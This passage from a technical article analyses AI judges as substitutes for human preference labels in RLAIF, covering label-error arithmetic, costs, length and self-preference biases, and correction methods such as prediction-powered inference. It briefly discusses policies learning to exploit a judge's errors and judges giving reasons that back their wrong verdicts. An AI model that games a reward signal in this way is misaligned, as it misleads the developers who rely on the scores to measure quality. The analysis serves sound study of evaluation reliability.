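DPO uses only the difference between the two essays, while the new term also keeps the policy's output close to a typical preferred essay, including in length. The style improvements disappeared with w at 0.3 but remained with w at 0.1. At 0.1, the judge gave the policy a win rate of 0.771 against the original model, with an interval from 0.600 to 0.923. The paper gives two figures for this policy's median length, 213 and 156 characters, both below the original model's 237.

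The extra data produced no detectable gain in the judge's comparisons. The repaired policy beat the first one in 48% of them, with an interval from 28% to 68%. All the training pairs came from the same 24 prompts, so new prompts might have helped more than additional pairs.

The judge had to pass a test with known answers before it labelled any pairs, and it got all 16 right. Such a test shows that a judge notices certain differences, but people may not care about those differences. Qian acknowledges that the link between the judge's preferences and human preferences remains unconfirmed, and estimates that about 60 blind comparisons by people could detect a 70% preference for the new policy with 80% power.

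## What disagreement means for replacing human labels

A judge that disagrees with people on a fifth of pairs can still be a good substitute for them if its errors are random, since a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. If the errors are systematic, the reward model learns them, and training it on more labels makes it reproduce them more closely.

### The price of random errors

Suppose a judge reverses the human verdict at random on a share e of pairs. If people prefer one type of response to another with probability p, the judge's labels favour it with probability

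0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5).

The lead that the reward model has to detect shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

In the summarisation tests by Lee and colleagues, PaLM 2 Large agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs, so e is 0.22 and the developer would need 3.2 times as many labels from it as from people. For PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which agreed on 62.7%, the factor is 15.5. If people prefer summaries that keep the writer's question 55% of the time, detecting this preference with 80% power would take about 780 human labels, 2,500 labels from the large model or 12,200 from the small one.

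The same factor, 1 − 2e, appears when correcting a judge's average score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality by J, the share of good responses the judge accepts plus the share of bad ones it rejects, minus 1. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e. The variance of one standard correction grows with 1/J².

Whether AI labels save money depends on both these factors and the difference in price. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 could label a pair of summaries in both orders for $0.06, while Google's annotation service would charge $0.67. At that GPT-4 price, the AI labels needed to replace one human label would cost about $0.19 at 78% agreement and $0.93 at 62.7%, and a judge would break even at about 65%. The small model would still be cheaper than human labeling at 62.7% agreement if it cost less than about 4 cents a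 pair, which it probably would.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge. Each extra label also needs a new pair of responses, because a judge given the same pair again will mostly repeat its error.

Careful human labels cost much more than $0.67. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports average pay of $25 an hour and an average of 12 minutes per comparison, or about $5 per label. For that, each annotator judged five qualities and gave written reasons. Compared with $5 labels, an AI judge at $0.06 per label would break even at about 55% agreement, which is barely better than chance, so if all errors were random, there would be little reason to pay for human labels.

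### Noisy human labels and hard pairs

The formula treats human labels as the truth, but people make errors too. Suppose two people agree with each other on a share g of pairs, the judge agrees with one person on a share a, and all their errors are independent. The number of judge labels that replace one human label is then

(2g − 1)² / (2a − 1)².

| Agreement between two people | Labels needed from a judge with 78% agreement | Labels needed from a judge with 62.7% agreement |
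|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 9.9 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The middle rows are more realistic than the last row, even though the last row is close to the estimated agreement between people on this dataset. In the last row, PaLM 2 Large seems to give better labels than a person, but its 78% comes only from pairs that the human rater was highly confident about.

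A judge's error rate also varies with the difficulty of the pair. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to label pairs from the same dataset, in which raters had recorded their confidence from 1 to 9. Llama's accuracy fell as the raters' confidence fell, as did the accuracy of an 8B reward model trained by conventional RLAIF. Some of the drop must come from the human labels, which are less reliable when the rater was unsure.

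A single error rate for the whole dataset can therefore mislead. A judge that is right on 90% of easy pairs and 66% of hard ones averages 78% if the dataset has equal numbers of each. Replacing one human label would take 1.6 judge labels on the easy pairs and 9.8 on the hard ones. When a policy's responses become similar in quality, most of the pairs it produces will be hard.

To reduce the effect of label noise, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on easy pairs first. They prompted a model to write one good and one bad response, so the prompts determined the label without a judge. Later stages paired these with ordinary responses. The last stage used two ordinary responses, which Llama 3.3 70B labelled, so only a quarter of the pairs needed a judge.

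With a 2B Gemma model as the policy, this raised the win rate against the base model from conventional RLAIF's 83% to 92% on harmlessness, from 86% to 93% on helpfulness and from 80% to 88% on summarisation. Methods that sorted pairs by estimated difficulty also beat conventional RLAIF on harmlessness and summarisation, so training order probably matters as well as the cleaner labels. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the new policies.

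### Errors that more labels don't remove

*PRIMEAPE* gives some of the best evidence on systematic errors. For each of 243 instructions in seven languages, Mikhailov and colleagues collected responses from five models and paired them, for a total of 2,205 pairs. For each pair, an annotator chose the better response or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve AI judges from 2024 and 2025 then did the same, ranging from small models such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

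Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer response more often than people did. On average, judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, judges and people chose the longer response almost equally often when the two lengths were within 25% of each other. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer responses also differ in content, so the gap may not come from length alone.

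The average judge's bias of 4.7 points limits accuracy no matter how many AI labels a developer collects. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people choose the longer response. The typical sampling error from about 110 human labels is also 4.7 points, so even a million labels from the average judge would be no more accurate. A million labels from a judge with a bias of 9.1 points would be about as accurate as 30 human labels.

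The judges also tended to favour responses from related models, by 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model. But GPT-4o mini, which favoured its own responses by 10 points, marked GPT-4's down by 7, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. Self-preference was strongest for overall quality and naturalness and weakest for safety.

In RLAIF, both responses in a pair usually come from the same policy, so a judge's general preference for that policy's responses doesn't favor either one. Self-preference is a bigger problem when training pairs mix responses from several models, or when a judge compares the finished policy with a competitor.

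The judges also often disagreed with the annotator on the same comparisons. When one of the five best judges disagreed with the annotator, another also did 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall. All five agreed on a verdict that differed from the annotator's in 8.9% of comparisons. If each had disagreed independently 38% of the time, all five would have disagreed with the annotator in less than 1% of comparisons.

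Some errors were still independent enough for voting to help. A majority vote of these five judges was 68.2% accurate, compared with an average of 63.6% for the individual judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro alone reached 68.8%, and adding the weaker judges made the vote less accurate.

The shared errors may come partly from the human labels. Only one person labelled each comparison, although a second person reviewed the work. If the labeller made a mistake or had unusual taste, good judges would all disagree with the label, and this would look like a shared error. The benchmark can't show how often this happened. But labelling mistakes would not explain why the judges' excess preference for long responses grows with the difference in length.

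Developers can't reliably find a judge's errors by reading its reasons. When a judge's verdict was wrong, people who saw only its written reasons could tell in 87% of cases which verdict it had given, and the reasons pointed to the annotator's choice in 2%. Because the reasons usually support the wrong verdict, a developer who checks whether the two match will approve most of the errors.

### When people themselves differ

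Some disagreement between a judge and people isn't an error by either. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators called 95.1% of French pairs a tie for naturalness but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs. For truthfulness, ties ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish. The responses may have differed between languages, but gaps this large probably also reflect annotators' differing ideas of how big a difference has to be to count. On French naturalness, always giving the most common label scored better than any of the twelve judges.

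These ties matter for training because the usual training data record a winner for each pair. Annotators saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of all comparisons, and the judges called ties far less often. If a judge picks a winner at random in such cases, it only adds noise, but if it tends to pick the longer response, it trains the reward model to score longer responses higher even when they are no better. A developer can avoid this by letting the judge declare a tie and leaving tied pairs out, although the judges in this test often failed to use that option.

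A judge can also lose information when it is right about the majority. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a type of pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that split corresponds to a difference of 0.41 between the two rewards. A judge that always picks the majority choice would produce labels that split 100 to 0, and training on them would push the rewards as far apart as the reward model allows. Those rewards would then push a policy much more strongly toward serving the 60% at the expense of the 40%.

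Labels such as 0.6 to 0.4 could preserve the split among people, but only if the judge's probabilities match it. A judge's probability usually reflects confidence in its own verdict rather than the share of people who would agree. The examiners in the Thai bar study were each confident but still disagreed, because the marking rules left one question open. To learn how people divide, a developer needs several human labels on at least some of the pairs.

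### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Human labels are most efficient when the goal is a single average, such as the share of a policy's responses that people would approve. The judge rates all N responses, and people label a random sample of n. The estimate is then

human average on the n + λ × (judge's average on all N − judge's average on the n).

Suppose the judge approves 70% of 10,000 responses. In a random sample of 100, it approves 72% and people approve 60%. The judge's ratings suggest that the sample is slightly better than the full set, so the estimate of human approval for the full set should be a little below 60%. With λ at 0.5, it is 59%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it raises both of the judge's averages equally.

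This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Current versions estimate λ from the data, so that it is close to 0 for a useless judge and close to 1 for a very accurate one. If r is the correlation between judge and human labels, the sample of n human labels is worth about

n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N))

labels, according to the formula that Arawjo recommends for planning such studies. With r = 0.5, 100 human labels among 10,000 responses are worth about 133. They would be worth 110 with a correlation of 0.3, 194 with 0.7 and 505 with 0.9. Having the judge rate 1,000 responses instead of 10,000 would only lower the 133 to 129, so a better judge helps far more than additional ratings.

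In Arawjo's simulations, a judge with an r² of 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63) made each human label as useful as 1.57 labels on average. He advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge whose r² is below 0.2. The two small judges in Tiwari's study would fall well short.

A gain of 33 labels from 10,000 ratings seems tiny compared with the result of the random-error calculation. When two verdicts are equally common and errors are symmetric, r equals 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, so a correlation of 0.5 means 75% accuracy. If a developer knew that the errors were random and how often they occurred, 10,000 such labels would be worth 2,500 human ones. PPI assumes neither, so it has to estimate the judge's bias from the same 100 human labels, which limits the accuracy of the result.

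The correction can still change a conclusion. Arawjo constructed data in which a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it, and the judge favoured long text. The judge's raw ratings of 60 practice sessions put the new prompt 0.08 points behind. With 15 human labels for each version, the corrected estimate put it 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32, and nobody had to identify the length bias to remove it. The judge's agreement with the human labels had looked very good, at 0.83 out of 1, and did not reveal the bias.

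### Corrections that reuse old labels

Another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates once and use them to correct later results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of good responses that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad ones that it rejects. If a judge accepts 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones, it will approve 60% of a set in which half are good. The formula turns this back into 50%.

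But estimating the judge's error rates also takes human labels, so the correction can require more of them than not using the judge at all. Suppose the team wants a 95% interval 10 points wide and the judge can rate unlimited responses. According to the variance formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the correction would take about 640 human labels. Averaging human labels without the judge would take 384, and PPI would take about 240.

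Unlike PPI, which needs labels from the set being measured, this method may be able to reuse its error rates when the share of good responses changes. That only works if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is good. Fiedler tested this on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A comparison that used the same error rates for both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence.

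A developer who compares a policy before and after RLAIF faces the same danger, because the new policy may have learned to write responses that the judge overrates. The developer can't detect this from human labels of the old policy's responses.

### Why the formula doesn't carry over to reward models

The PPI formula doesn't guarantee that 100 human labels can also correct 10,000 AI labels for training a reward model. Correcting an average only requires an estimate of the judge's average error. A reward model must learn which responses are better in many different situations, and the judge's scores may be too high in some and too low in others. Subtracting the average error from every score wouldn't fix this, because all the rankings would stay the same.

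In principle, the developer can apply the same idea to the training loss, which is also an average over pairs. They would compute the loss on all the judge's labels, then use the pairs that have both kinds of label to add the loss on human labels minus the loss on judge labels. But a model with billions of parameters can fit 100 pairs almost perfectly. After that, its performance on those pairs is a poor guide to its performance on the other 9,900, and the correction stops working. Arawjo notes that PPI was designed for averages and regression coefficients, and even common rank-based tests needed a new derivation.

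The correlation that matters is different too. When estimating an average, a judge is useful if it can tell which prompts get good responses, so the pooled correlation counts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive what counts in reinforcement learning. If a small training step changes each response's probability in proportion to the judge's score relative to that prompt's average, true quality changes by about

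step size × average over prompts of (true score × judge's relative score).

The average on the right is the covariance between the two scores within each prompt, so differences between prompts don't affect it. For the judge in Landesberg's main test, r² is 0.22 across all prompts but 0.07 within prompts. That judge would be marginally useful for estimating an average and much less useful for training.

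The within-prompt correlation also changes as the policy changes. In Ye and Benton's experiments, it fell during training, and measuring it well took on the order of 1,000 expert scores. True quality sometimes declined while the correlation was still positive, so the approximation is only a rough guide over a long training run.

### Mixing human and AI labels

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels is to train one reward model on both. Lee and colleagues did this for summarisation, using PaLM 2 Large for the AI labels. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. In a direct comparison of the two policies, people preferred the one trained on both kinds of label 48% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

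The random-error model suggests why there was so little to gain. If, on close pairs, a developer adds one AI label with 78% accuracy for every human label and weights them equally, the mixture is worth about 22% more than the human labels alone. Weighting each source by its reliability would raise the gain to 31%. The dataset already had about 92,000 comparisons, so a gain of that size may not have made a visible difference, and any systematic errors in the AI labels would have made the gain smaller.

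Mixing in a weaker judge's labels can do harm even if all the judge's errors are random. If a developer added an equal number of labels with 62.7% accuracy and treated them like human ones, the noise would outweigh the added information, and the combined set would be equivalent to 79% of the original human labels. The developer should at least give the judge's labels a lower weight or keep only the pairs on which the judge is reliable.

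Lee and colleagues suggest two other arrangements that they did not test. A developer could train a policy on AI feedback and then collect human preferences on its responses. This seems promising because the human labels would cover the kinds of response that the judge had rewarded, including any it had overrated. The developer could also collect far more AI labels than human ones, since AI labels are cheaper.

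Another option is to have AI judges label some qualities and people label others. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI work used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. *PRIMEAPE* gives some support for this approach, because it found that length bias and self-preference varied with the quality being judged. Both were relatively strong for naturalness, so human labels may be worth paying for there.

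A developer could also let the judge label easy pairs and send hard ones to people. The developer can identify hard pairs by checking whether a strong reward model gives the two responses similar scores, or whether the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Lin and colleagues showed that the gap between the reward model's scores tends to be smaller when human raters are less confident. But people also disagree on these pairs, so each human label is noisier. The developer may need several people per pair, which raises the cost further.

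Selecting pairs by the judge's uncertainty also misses the errors it makes confidently. In 8.9% of *PRIMEAPE* comparisons, five judges all agreed on an answer that differed from the annotator's. These pairs would look easy, so nobody would send them to a person. Some human labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs. PPI also needs a random sample to give a valid estimate.

Ye and Benton tested two ways of selecting responses for expert feedback. One picked the responses where a small judge's repeated scores varied most, and the other picked those where the judge and the expert disagreed most. Neither improved the judge's agreement with the expert more than random selection did. The judge saw only five to ten selected examples in its prompt, or a rubric based on them, so selection might still help when a reward model trains on thousands of examples.

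### Getting more from each expert judgement

The main experiments by Ye and Benton suggest that it may be better to collect richer feedback repeatedly during training. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert, writing a critique and a score for each response. A copy of the small model was the judge during reinforcement learning.

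Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 of them and raised quality by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The researchers measured each method that used fewer expert scores by the share of this gain it achieved.

| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge with the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
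| Small judge with rubrics based on the expert's feedback | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Small judge trained on the expert's critiques, larger sample | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |
| Small judge trained on the expert's critiques, smaller sample | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The first row is close to direct RLAIF with a small zero-shot judge. This setup captured a small part of the possible gain for Qwen and a larger part for the stronger Haiku. The researchers used the expert to find when quality began to fall, so the results could have been worse without the expert. Better prompts helped Qwen but not Haiku.

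Training the judge worked much better. The researchers first trained it on expert critiques of the original policy's responses, then updated it every few hundred steps with critiques of the policy's latest responses. The updates let the expert correct errors that the policy had begun to exploit, which isn't possible with a fixed set of labels.

The written critiques were essential. For the stories, a reward model trained only on the expert's scores, with as much data as the larger sample, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. Critiques without scores worked as well as critiques with them. With a critique, the judge can see what is wrong with a story rather than only that it scored 60, so it may be less likely to attribute the score to an irrelevant feature such as length.

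It is unclear how well these savings would carry over to human experts. The expert in the study was a single language model with fairly consistent standards. Human experts would disagree with one another, so the judge would need more critiques to learn their shared standards. The model expert also scored the final results, so its biases counted as quality. The study covers two tasks, and the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

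Even the smaller samples would be expensive to collect from people. They started at 3,000 critiques and grew by 1,500 with each update, reaching 4,500 after the first. If each critique took 12 minutes, as each comparison did for *PRIMEAPE* annotators, 4,500 would take 900 hours. That would cost $22,500 at the annotators' rate of $25 an hour, and people qualified to assess research plans would charge considerably more.
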